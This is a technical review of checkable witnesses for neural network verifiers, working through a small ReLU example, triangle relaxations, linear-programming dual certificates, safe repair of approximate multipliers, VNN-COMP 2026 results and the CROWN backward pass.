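# Checkable witnesses for relaxation-based and bound-propagation neural network verifiers

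## What these verifiers compute and why their answers need a witness

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a given region. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses networks that read five measurements about a nearby aircraft and choose one of five advisories for the pilot. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, as paraphrased by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. A proof covers every such situation, including those that testing would miss.

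Many verifiers try to prove a property of a neural network by replacing the network with linear inequalities, computing a bound from them, and comparing the bound with the property. They do this in floating-point arithmetic, often on a graphics processor, inside a large and fast-changing code base, and they print only a one-word answer. A witness (papers also call it a certificate or a proof) is data that the verifier exports with a positive answer so that a separate program, the checker, can confirm it. The checker can be small because it only has to follow the argument, not find it.

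### The question and its two answers

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds constants, which gives every neuron a number s, its pre-activation. The neuron then outputs z = ReLU(s) = max(0, s). It is "on" when s is positive and "off" otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand:

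- inputs x1 and x2, each in [-1, 1]
- s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 - x2
- z1 = ReLU(s1) and z2 = ReLU(s2)
- output y = z1 + z2

The largest possible output is 2. Depending on which neurons are on, y equals 0, s1, s2 or s1 + s2, which is 2·x1. None of these exceeds 2 on the input square, and y equals 2 at the point (1, 0).

Cordeiro and colleagues write the general problem with a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The verifier must decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x, where f is the network. A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. In VNN-LIB, the standard property format, users write the negated question ("is there a bad input?"), so tools print "sat" when the property is violated and "unsat" when it holds.

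Suppose the property is "y is at most 1.5", and a verifier returns "violated" with the point (1, 0). Anyone can check this answer by running the network at that point, which gives s1 = 1, s2 = 1 and y = 2. The check is valid however the verifier found the point, even if it did so by luck or through a bug.

Now suppose the property is "y is at most 3.5" and the answer is "holds". No single input can be run through the network to confirm this. One could go through the on/off patterns, as above, but their number doubles with every neuron, and an ACAS Xu network has 300. No known method avoids this growth in general. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, for which Edoardo Manino generates random logical formulas and translates each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer.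 The network has a bad input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, but no known proof format is always short for unsatisfiable formulas, or for networks whose property holds. Every "holds" therefore has a witness, if only the full list of cases, but there is no guarantee of a small one.

### What a competition can catch

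VNN-COMP, the annual contest for these tools, has to score answers despite this asymmetry. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points whether the property holds or is violated, and a timeout earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn.

The organisers usually do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the organisers judge the one that claims a violation to be right if it produces a valid counterexample and wrong otherwise. They require no evidence from the tool that answered "holds".

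Even counterexamples, the easier answers to check, needed careful rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. In the example, "y is at most 2" holds, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input square allows the point (1.00005, 0), where y = 2.0001. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct under the rules. For 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input and recomputed every output in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output missed by at most 0.0001 still earned its points, but it no longer counted against a tool that had answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference run also has finite precision, so results right at the boundary may still change with the details of execution.

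Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers penalised in the regular track, which held 3,373 of the instances:

| Tool | "Holds" answers credited | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest over 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 683 | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
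| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 799 | 10 | 7 on a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 878 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The third column mixes false proofs with botched refutations. Agate's 955 probably include few false proofs, since its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the tool received no credit for any violation. Ladner and colleagues give no such breakdown for NeuralSAT and nnenum. Tools can go wrong even on small networks, such as those in safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The one entry for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, came on a benchmark that its own team had proposed, with counterexamples planted where standard attacks tend to miss them.

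Better-known verifiers topped the same column in some earlier years. Marabou was first with 403 in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), and NeuralSAT was first with 35 in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

The errors that could never appear in the table are more worrying than the ones in it, because a false "holds" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. This check works well on safeNLP, where three tools each found all 662 established violations. It hardly works on the vision-transformer benchmark, where ACT answered "holds" on all 200 instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT may have a better method for this kind of network, but the benchmark's creators filtered out most images with a known counterexample,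 and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. Other tools were therefore unlikely to refute the remaining 77 answers, even if they were wrong.

SobolBox samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and answers "holds" if it finds no counterexample. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Because the scoring does not distinguish a proof from a correct guess, the organisers still credited it with 204 of them and gave it two penalties. It got a perfect score on one benchmark, where 59 properties hold and one does not.

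*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that the correct answer for an instance is generally known only once someone has a valid counterexample. The 2026 organisers say they eventually want to require tools to produce proofs for their "unsat" answers.

### Intervals, triangles and linear programs

The best-performing tools of 2026 combine linear bounds with case splitting, so such a proof would mostly contain the numbers behind those bounds. The running example contains all of these elements.

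The crudest method is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds one layer at a time. If x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1], then s1 and s2 lie in [-2, 2], so z1 and z2 lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. These bounds are valid, but 4 is twice the true maximum because the method ignores how the neurons depend on each other. s1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and s2 = 2 requires x2 = -1, so no input can produce both. The upper bound of 4 is therefore too loose to prove that y is at most 3.5.

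A relaxation keeps some of the connection. It is a set of linear inequalities that contains every behaviour of the network and possibly more. The layers' sums are linear already, so only the ReLU needs replacing. Write l and u for lower and upper limits on a neuron's pre-activation. These are its intermediate bounds, and in the example the intervals have just supplied them: l = -2 and u = 2. If l is at least 0, then z = s, and if u is at most 0, then z = 0. Neither case loses anything. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and for it the standard choice is three inequalities:

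- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u·(s - l)/(u - l)

The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three enclose a triangle in the plane of s and z, hence the name triangle relaxation. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. The relaxation is sound only if l and u are valid bounds on s. If s can exceed the stated u, for example, the slanted line excludes values the network can reach, and anything derived from it may be false even if the later arithmetic is correct.

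With l = -2 and u = 2 the slanted line becomes z ≤ s/2 + 1. Adding the two copies gives

y = z1 + z2 ≤ (s1 + s2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The upper bound of 3 proves the property with 0.5 to spare. It exceeds the true maximum of 2 because the relaxation allows points that the real network cannot produce. At the input (1, 0), for example, both pre-activations are 1, so the real network gives z1 = z2 = 1, but the triangle relaxation allows z1 = z2 = 1.5.

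Maximising y subject to these inequalities is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its optimum is exactly 3. A solver can also return a dual solution, which gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier so that the weighted constraints sum to the bound y ≤ 3. This works because of weak duality, which can be shown in two lines for the problem of maximising c·v subject to A·v ≤ b.

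- Choose multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = cᵀ.
- Then every feasible v satisfies c·v = λᵀA·v ≤ λᵀb.

After substituting for s1 and s2, the constraints that matter in the example are

- z1 - (x1 + x2)/2 ≤ 1
- z2 - (x1 - x2)/2 ≤ 1
- x1 ≤ 1

and the multipliers are 1, 1 and 1. Add the lines up and all the x terms cancel, leaving z1 + z2 ≤ 3. Nobody has to trust the solver that produced the three multipliers, or even know that 3 is the optimum. Any other multipliers that pass the two conditions would prove some bound too, perhaps a weaker one. (A close relative, the Farkas vector, combines constraints into an outright contradiction.)

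Verifiers in the CROWN family compute the same kind of bound without a solver. They use linear bound propagation, which bounds the output by a linear function of the input, substituting backwards one layer at a time. In the example, that function is x1 + 2 from the middle of the derivation above, with coefficients 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 and a constant of 2. The final step takes the function's worst case over the input square. For a lower bound on y, the method instead needs a line below each ReLU, and any line z ≥ α·s with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Setting α = 0 for both neurons gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1 and hence only y ≥ -2. Both bounds are correct, so a checker can accept any slopes in the permitted range and leave the verifier to choose good ones.

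Some true properties cannot be proved by any single relaxation of this kind. For example, the linear program cannot prove that y is at most 2.5, because its upper bound on y is 3. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and bounds each case separately. The witness becomes a tree with a handful of numbers at each leaf, rather than just one handful, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input.

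### Where rounding comes in

All the arithmetic so far was exact, but verifiers round their results. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, where each operation rounds to the nearest number the format can hold.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. If the program then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0 instead of 1. If that result was the upper limit on a neuron's pre-activation, the verifier will treat the neuron as permanently off although it can turn on, and every later step will depend on that mistake.

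Ordinary rounding errors are far smaller than this and would not matter with a margin of 0.5, as in the running example. They matter when the margin is small or when large terms cancel. Someone can also create these conditions deliberately, and Komendantskaya (2025) notes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that others have shown such weaknesses can be exploited maliciously. In their review of the first three competitions, the organisers judged that "few or none of the submitted tools are floating point sound", so a tool whose method is correct on paper might still give a false "holds". PyRAT's developers do claim that their tool is floating-point sound, but only when it runs on a CPU.

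One standard remedy is exact rational arithmetic, which uses fractions whose numerators and denominators can be arbitrarily large. It never rounds, so it gets 1 for the sum above. The other is outward rounding, which keeps the floating-point format but rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. The next 32-bit floating-point number above 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the upper limit comes out as 2, which is loose but valid.

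### An untrusted producer and a trusted checker

Komendantskaya considers it close to infeasible to remove the doubt by proving a mature verifier correct, because such a tool is a complex library spanning several platforms. The proof would also have to keep up with new heuristics every year.

The alternative came from developers of SAT and SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas. They also had large, heavily optimised code that nobody could verify, so they had their solvers output evidence for each answer. Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, call this certified reasoning, in which a tool outputs a conclusion together with a proof that others can check independently. They describe it as long established for SAT solvers but still nascent for neural networks. They applied it to networks whose neurons carry a single bit, where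 floating-point error does not arise, and obtained certified answers for 99% of the "unsat" queries in their benchmark. Their checking pipeline also exposed a bug in their own solver, in code that tracks which constraints need attention. This is a decent argument for the approach, because experienced solver developers had missed the bug in their own code.

A witness changes what one has to trust. The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware whose errors could make a false result look proved. Without a witness, it includes the whole verifier and the optimisation and graphics libraries underneath. With a witness, it no longer includes the verifier, but it still includes the checker and whatever reads the network and the property into it. If the verifier makes a mistake, the worst outcome is a witness that the checker rejects. A rejection means only that this argument for the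 property fails, not that the property is false. Komendantskaya therefore says that the checker should be significantly simpler than the verifier and should give strong guarantees that its own code is correct.

Vibecheck, the runner-up of VNN-COMP 2026, is described by its developers as "vibe-coded". They created it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It got 1,947 credited "holds" answers in the regular track and no penalties. It is hard to say whether the way the code was written should count for or against those answers. Witnesses would let users check the answers without having to decide.

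The value of a witness then depends on what the verifier must export, what arithmetic the checker uses, and what acceptance proves. For "y is at most 3.5", the export looks trivial because it contains only three multipliers, all equal to 1. But the slanted lines also depend on the limits -2 and 2, and a checker that accepts those limits without verifying them changes what must be trusted without reducing it. A checker that only recomputes intervals would avoid that problem, but its upper bound is 4, which is too loose to confirm the property. Computing with fractions is safe but may be slow on large networks, while outward rounding is faster but loosens the bound slightly at each step. Acceptance proves y ≤ 3 for the network computed in real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic.

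## Repairing an approximate linear-programming dual solution

The running example needed only three multipliers, all equal to 1, and adding up the lines was enough to check them. For a real network, a floating-point solver returns multipliers that are long decimals and satisfy the dual conditions only approximately. A checker can still get a valid bound from them by calculating the most their errors could change the bound and loosening the bound by that amount.

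### Two exact tests

Write the relaxation as A·v ≤ b, where v lists every variable: inputs, pre-activations and neuron outputs. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives two tests for multipliers λ, both in exact fractions. The entailment test decides whether λ proves a claim c·v ≤ τ. It accepts if

- λ ≥ 0
- λᵀA = cᵀ
- λᵀb ≤ τ

Acceptance proves the claim by weak duality: every v that satisfies the constraints has c·v = λᵀA·v ≤ λᵀb ≤ τ.

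The Farkas test decides whether λ proves that the constraints have no solution at all. It accepts if λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. If some v did satisfy the constraints, the weighted sum would give 0 ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. A verifier can use this test by adding the negated property to the relaxation, for instance "y is at least 3.5", and showing that nothing satisfies the result. (Marabou's proof trees contain Farkas vectors for this purpose.)

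Either test takes one pass over the matrix plus some comparisons. The tests are also complete for the relaxation, meaning that if a claim holds on the relaxation, some λ passes. This follows from linear-programming duality. If the relaxation's constraints have a solution and c·v has a finite maximum on it, there are multipliers for which λᵀb equals that maximum, and they can be rational when the data are rational.

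Gokavarapu also proves that if a Farkas vector exists, there is one with at most d + 1 non-zero entries, where d is the number of variables, regardless of the number of constraints. The proof scales a Farkas vector so that its entries sum to 1, and minimises λᵀb over all non-negative vectors λ with λᵀA = 0 and the same sum. This linear program has d + 1 equality constraints, so it has an optimal corner solution with at most d + 1 non-zero entries.

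The saving is limited because d counts every variable in the relaxation, not just the network's inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, Gokavarapu's encoding has 610 variables: 5 inputs, 300 pre-activations, 300 neuron outputs and 5 final outputs. If every neuron is unstable, there are roughly 2,100 inequalities, and the theorem allows up to 611 of them to have non-zero multipliers.

The preprint supports all this with proofs and worked examples but no experiments, and one of the examples contains an error. In that example, two inputs lie in [0, 1], and the relaxation gives z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4, so z1 + z2 is at most 1/2. The entailment multipliers for this bound are correct. To demonstrate the Farkas test, Gokavarapu adds the constraint z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12 and gives multipliers of 0 for the two input limits and 1 for the other three constraints. The weighted sum then still contains -x1/4 and -x2/4,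 so the test would reject these multipliers. Changing the multipliers on the input limits to 1/4 cancels both terms and gives the contradiction 0 ≤ -1/12. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a verifier designed around the same tests but only outlines an experimental protocol for it.

### Why a solver's multipliers fail

The entailment test requires λᵀA to equal cᵀ exactly, and a floating-point solver rarely returns a λ that satisfies this. For example, if the problem is to maximise v subject to 3·v ≤ 1, the right multiplier is 1/3, which no binary floating-point number equals. The nearest 64-bit floating-point number gives 1 - 2⁻⁵⁴ when multiplied by 3 in exact arithmetic, so the test rejects it.

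Running the test in floating point would be worse. The product would round to exactly 1, so the test would accept and treat a bound slightly below 1/3 as proved. That bound is false, since v = 1/3 satisfies the constraint.

Real solvers are much further off than this, because they stop once the conditions hold to within a tolerance. A checker can't simply adopt the same tolerance, because an error of 0.000001 in the coefficient of a variable that can reach a million may change the bound by 1.

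### Charging the error to the bound

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, gave the standard repair. Consider minimising c·v subject to A·v ≥ b, where each variable v_j also has limits l_j ≤ v_j ≤ u_j. Take any λ ≥ 0 and compute the residual r = c - Aᵀλ, which would be zero if λ passed the equality test. Then every feasible v satisfies

c·v = λᵀA·v + r·v ≥ λᵀb + Σ r_j·v_j ≥ λᵀb + Σ min(r_j·l_j, r_j·u_j).

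The first step rewrites c using the definition of r. The second uses λ ≥ 0 and A·v ≥ b, as in ordinary weak duality. The third holds because r_j·v_j is linear in v_j, so its minimum over an interval is at an endpoint. The last expression is the safe dual bound. The argument does not assume that λ is close to optimal or that it came from a solver, so the bound is valid for any λ ≥ 0, although a poor choice makes it weak.

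The limits l_j and u_j are also constraints, and the repair in effect gives them multipliers. A positive r_j becomes the multiplier on v_j ≥ l_j, and the absolute value of a negative r_j becomes the multiplier on v_j ≤ u_j. The equality then holds exactly, so the enlarged vector passes the entailment test.

A program that does this in floating point needs three steps:

1. Set every negative multiplier to 0. Solvers return values such as -10⁻¹² where the exact answer is 0. Since any non-negative λ will do, this clamping needs no further argument, and the residual picks up the difference.
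2. Compute a lower and an upper limit for each r_j with outward rounding, treating the stored multipliers as exact numbers.
3. For each variable, multiply both limits of r_j by l_j and by u_j, take the smallest of the four products, and add it to λᵀb, rounding down throughout.

*A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, recommends using an interval-arithmetic library for this instead of writing code to switch the rounding mode, because the library makes the formula simpler and the bound tighter.

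The entries of A may also need rounding, such as the slope of 1/3 in the slanted line for a neuron with limits -2 and 1. Jansson (2004) gives bounds that remain valid when each number in the linear program is known only to lie in an interval, so a checker could enclose the slope between two floating-point numbers. When all variables have finite limits, computing his lower bound takes on the order of n² operations, and Keil notes in *Lurupa* that the bound coincides with Neumaier and Shcherbina's.

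### The running example with a wrong multiplier

The running example asks for an upper bound on y = z1 + z2. For a maximum with constraints A·v ≤ b, the same argument gives the bound λᵀb + Σ max(r_j·l_j, r_j·u_j). The two constraints that need multipliers are the slanted lines:

- z1 - (x1 + x2)/2 ≤ 1
- z2 - (x1 - x2)/2 ≤ 1

The earlier third constraint, x1 ≤ 1, is now a limit on a variable. With the exact multipliers 1 and 1, λᵀb is 2. The only non-zero residual is 1, on x1, and it adds 1, so the bound is 3, as before.

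Now suppose the solver returns 0.999 for the first line. Then λᵀb is 1.999, and the residuals are as follows:

| Variable | Limits | Residual | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | [-1, 1] | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| x2 | [-1, 1] | -0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| z1 | [0, 2] | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| z2 | [0, 2] | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 1.002, so the repaired bound is 3.001, which still proves "y is at most 3.5". Without the repair, a program that multiplied the three right-hand sides by 0.999, 1 and 1 would report a bound of 2.999, which is wrong because the maximum of this relaxation is 3.

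Small choices in the repair affect the bound. If the program keeps the solver's multiplier of 1 on x1 ≤ 1 and only adds to it, the bound is 3.002. The formula above replaces that multiplier with a better one, 0.9995. Multipliers of 0 on both slanted lines give a bound of 4, the same as interval bound propagation, so even a useless witness gives a bound no worse than that here.

The repair also works for Farkas vectors, with c set to zero. If the safe lower bound on 0·v is positive, no v can satisfy the constraints, because 0·v is always 0. For example, adding the constraint "z1 + z2 is at least 3.5" to the example with a multiplier of 1, and keeping the multipliers 0.999 and 1 on the slanted lines, gives a lower bound of 0.499, so the constraints are infeasible.

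### What the repair loses

Steffy and Wolter (2011), in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, call this repair primal-bound-shift (later papers shorten it to bound-shift). They show exactly how much worse the repaired bound is than the value of the solver's dual solution. The difference is the sum, over all variables, of the absolute value of the residual times the absolute value of the variable's lower or upper limit, depending on the residual's sign.

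For the 610 variables of an ACAS Xu relaxation, repairing residuals of 10⁻⁹ with variable limits of size 1,000 would loosen the bound by at most 0.00061. If loose intervals pushed the limits up to a million, the loss could reach 0.61, which may be more than the property's margin. Tighter limits reduce this loss and also shrink the triangles.

Neumaier and Shcherbina already stated this condition in their 2002 preprint, *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*, where they offered the guarantee for problems whose variables have rigorous limits "of reasonable size". Guilbeau and colleagues give an example with larger limits, a small portfolio problem whose variables can run into the thousands. They solved it with Matlab's standard solver at default settings and repaired the result. The exact minimum is about 14,667 and the safe bound was 14,526, a loss of 1%. With the objective's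 sign reversed, the minimum is -18,000 and the safe bound was -18,963, a loss of 5%.

If a variable has no limit on the side determined by the residual's sign, the repair fails and the bound is infinite. This is common in general optimisation. Steffy and Wolter found that 31 of their 59 test problems lacked some variable limits. For such problems, Jansson's method changes the dual constraints slightly and solves again, repeating until the residuals have usable signs. In *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, Keil and Jansson (2006) tested the method on a well-known collection of real applications, 71% of which are ill-conditioned. They got rigorous bounds for the well-posed problems, but the method needed more computation as problems came closer to being ill-posed.

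A network relaxation avoids this failure because all its variables are bounded. The inputs lie in a bounded region, each pre-activation lies between its intermediate bounds l and u, and each neuron's output therefore lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The verifier already computes these bounds to build the triangle relaxations.

### Other repairs, and how they compare

Most of the measurements come from mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be integers. Network verification can be written in this form. Gokavarapu gives the standard encoding, in which each unstable ReLU has a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, with the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·δ and z ≤ s - l·(1 - δ). If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on s and z reduce to the triangle relaxation. Solvers use branch and bound for mixed-integer problems, with a linear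 program at every node of the tree.

Cook, Koch and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, built an exact solver of this kind inside SCIP, an open-source optimisation program. It solves the linear programs in floating point, makes the bounds safe afterwards, and picks the fastest repair that suits the problem. Bound-shift is one option, and these are others:

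- Project-and-shift, which Steffy and Wolter introduced, does without variable limits. It projects the approximate multipliers onto the set where the equality holds exactly. Some may turn negative in the process, so it then shifts the result towards an interior point of the dual problem until the signs are right. Finding that point means solving an extra linear program exactly, but only once for the whole tree.
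- Rational reconstruction replaces each decimal by a nearby fraction with a small denominator, which it finds through continued fractions. With denominators capped at 1,000, a multiplier of 0.9999999 becomes 1, and the entailment test may then pass with no loss at all. If the true multipliers are complicated fractions, this fails.
- Exact factorisation uses only the solver's basis, meaning its choice of which constraints hold with equality at the solution. It solves the corresponding linear equations in fractions and so recovers the exact numbers that the solver was approximating.
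- Exact linear programming continues until it has the true optimum in fractions. It gives the tightest bound and needs no limits, but it is the slowest.

Two studies measured these techniques on the two collections that Cook and colleagues had assembled, one of 57 problems that are easy for floating-point SCIP and one of 50 that are numerically difficult. Eifler and Gleixner (2021), in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, timed the repairs in a revised version of the exact solver. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, ran ordinary floating-point SCIP and then tried to confirm each leaf of its trees. They first tried the technique that needs the least computation, then used the next one only on the leaves that remained unconfirmed.

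| Technique | What it loses | Leaves settled, easy / difficult (Hoen and Gleixner) | Seconds per call, easy / difficult (Eifler and Gleixner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-shift | residual times limit | 93.76% / 99.69% | 0.0072 / 0.0247 |
| Project-and-shift | depends on the shift | not used | 0.0066 / 0.0356 |
| Rational reconstruction | nothing, if it succeeds | 2.93% / 0.0% | not timed |
| Exact factorisation | nothing, if the basis is optimal | 0.46% / 0.04% | not timed |
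| Exact linear program | nothing | 2.85% / 0.27% | 0.010 / 0.1556 |

The percentages for bound-shift include some leaves that needed no repair. The times are averages over the problems on which the solver called each method, so they do not compare the methods on the same linear programs. Even so, there seems to be less reason to avoid an exact solve than there used to be. In the original solver, an exact solve took 0.050 seconds on the easy collection and 0.42 seconds on the difficult one. Eifler and Gleixner attribute the improvement partly to a faster exact method and partly to project-and-shift taking over work on larger problems.

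Missing variable limits hurt bound-shift, as the theory predicts. On the easy problems with unbounded variables, the floating-point techniques settled only 65% of leaves, and 30% needed an exact linear program. On the other easy problems, these techniques still left about 5.6% of leaves unsettled, so finite limits are evidently not always enough. Ties may explain part of this, since an optimiser often has to show that a leaf cannot beat a solution it only equals, which leaves no margin for a repair to loosen the bound. A verifier usually has some margin, so I-sized losses like those in the running example should matter less, though neither study included a neural network.

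### How often the floating-point answer was wrong

Hoen and Gleixner mainly asked whether the solver's decisions had been right. They switched SCIP to a plain form of branch and bound and examined each leaf, where the solver had either accepted a solution, declared the linear program infeasible or discarded the case because its bound was good enough.

Only 0.0002% of these decisions were wrong on the easy collection (about 20 million leaves) and 0.0054% on the difficult one (about 8.4 million leaves). Even so, the solver made at least one wrong decision on 2 of the 57 easy problems and on 25 of the 50 difficult ones (23 when Hoen and Gleixner reordered the variables and constraints).

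Many wrong decisions did not change the final result. On a problem called vpm2, SCIP wrongly closed 39 of 688,018 leaves in one run and 178 of 649,085 in the other, but it returned the correct optimum both times. On aim-200, a single wrongly closed leaf out of 7,414 made SCIP declare the whole problem infeasible, although a solution with value 200 exists. In a verification query, where the constraints describe a counterexample, "infeasible" means that the property holds, so an error like this would make the verifier report "holds" falsely.

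Hoen and Gleixner tightened the tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, which eliminated many of the falsely accepted solutions but not all of the errors. The trees also grew, so runs took longer and rounding could go wrong at more leaves. For one problem, a result that had been confirmed at the looser tolerance could no longer be confirmed.

### Exact solving and its price

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes an exact mode that SCIP users can now switch on. It uses bound-shift and project-and-shift at most nodes and solves the linear program exactly if they fail. It also calls the exact solver at selected depths of the tree and whenever the floating-point bound is close to the value needed to close a node, because a small loss from the repair could then keep the node open.

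Eifler and Gleixner encountered the same problem when stopping a floating-point solver early. Stopping as soon as the bound passes the required value can save time, but the bound may fall short again after the repair. They therefore make the solver pass the required value by a small margin, based on the repair losses seen so far. A neural network verifier that exports multipliers could do the same with the property's threshold.

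The exact version of SCIP solved 161 runs on a standard benchmark collection within two hours, compared with 235 for floating-point SCIP restricted to the same features and 342 for default SCIP. At least one of the three versions solved 350 runs. On runs that all three solved, the exact version took 3.6 times as long as the restricted version and 6.8 times as long as the default. Much of the gap between the exact and default versions comes from features that nobody has yet made exact, so that gap is a poor measure of how much exact arithmetic slows the solver.

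Exact SCIP can also write a certificate in the VIPR format, which lists the weighted sums behind each bound and the case splits that join them. An independent program can check the file, and one such checker has been formally proved correct. In Eifler and Gleixner's tests on the easy collection, writing certificates raised the mean solving time from 32.6 to 65.6 seconds, while checking them took 0.9 seconds. On the difficult collection, the solving time rose from 41.6 to 63.0 seconds and checking took 0.5 seconds. One certificate revealed that the older exact solver had correctly declared a problem infeasible but used a faulty argument.

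### Repairing before or after export

Part of the extra solving time arises because bound-shift normally produces only a safe bound, while a certificate also needs the multipliers that prove it, including those on the variable limits. A neural network verifier can export the solver's raw multipliers and let the checker repair them, which keeps the file small. Alternatively, it can repair them itself and export the enlarged vector, so that the checker only has to run the entailment test.

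The formula's history is a reason to repair the dual solution before exporting it. Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in two of the formulas Neumaier and Shcherbina had published. On the portfolio problem with the reversed objective, the printed scheme gives a supposedly safe lower bound of -3,023, which is above the true minimum of -18,000. The team noticed the errors only because their own optimisation program kept producing contradictions, and they list more than thirty works that had cited the paper without reporting the mistake. They also note that solvers use different sign conventions for the dual values they return, so an implementer can easily introduce the same error again.

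If the checker does the repair, the repair code is part of the trusted computing base, and an error like this can make the checker accept a false claim. If the verifier does it instead, the error produces a vector that fails λᵀA = cᵀ, which the checker rejects. Repairing in the verifier requires exact arithmetic in the checker and one additional multiplier for each variable with a non-zero residual, which seems acceptable when the network is small enough. Either way, the proof still assumes that the limits l and u, and the relaxation rows built from them, are valid for the network.

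## Re-checking CROWN bounds and the intermediate bounds they rest on

Multipliers from a linear-programming solver need repair because the variables they should cancel never cancel exactly. Verifiers in the CROWN family avoid this problem by deriving their multipliers from the network's own weights, so a checker that repeats the calculation exactly finds no residual. The checker must still examine the lines that replaced each ReLU and the intermediate bounds l and u used to construct them. The lines are easy to check, but the intermediate bounds are harder because each needs its own proof. Most decisions about what to put in a witness concern how to supply those proofs efficiently.

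### The backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Singh, Gehr and colleagues published an equivalent method, DeepPoly, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

Suppose the goal is an upper bound on some target, such as the output y. The pass keeps one inequality true for every input in the region:

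target ≤ g·z + h

Here z lists the outputs of one layer, g holds a coefficient for each of them, and h is a constant. At the last hidden layer this is simply the definition of the target. The pass then works backwards:

1. Replace each ReLU by a line. If g_j is zero or positive, use the neuron's upper line, z_j ≤ a·s_j + b. The coefficient on s_j becomes g_j·a, and h grows by g_j·b. If g_j is negative, use the lower line, z_j ≥ α·s_j. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, so g_j·z_j ≤ g_j·α·s_j and the coefficient on s_j becomes g_j·α.
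2. Replace each pre-activation by its definition, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. This step is exact. Collecting the terms gives a new g and h.
3. Repeat both steps until z lists the network's inputs.
4. For each input, take its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if the coefficient is negative.

A lower bound comes from running the same pass on the negated target and negating the result. *Certified but Private* (2026) builds proofs of CROWN bounds that do not reveal the network's weights. It describes the pass as alternating between two invariants, an inequality in the neurons' outputs and an inequality in their pre-activations.

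In the running example, the pass for y repeats the earlier derivation. Both coefficients in y = z1 + z2 are positive, so the pass bounds each neuron by its upper line, z ≤ s/2 + 1. Substituting for s1 and s2 then gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

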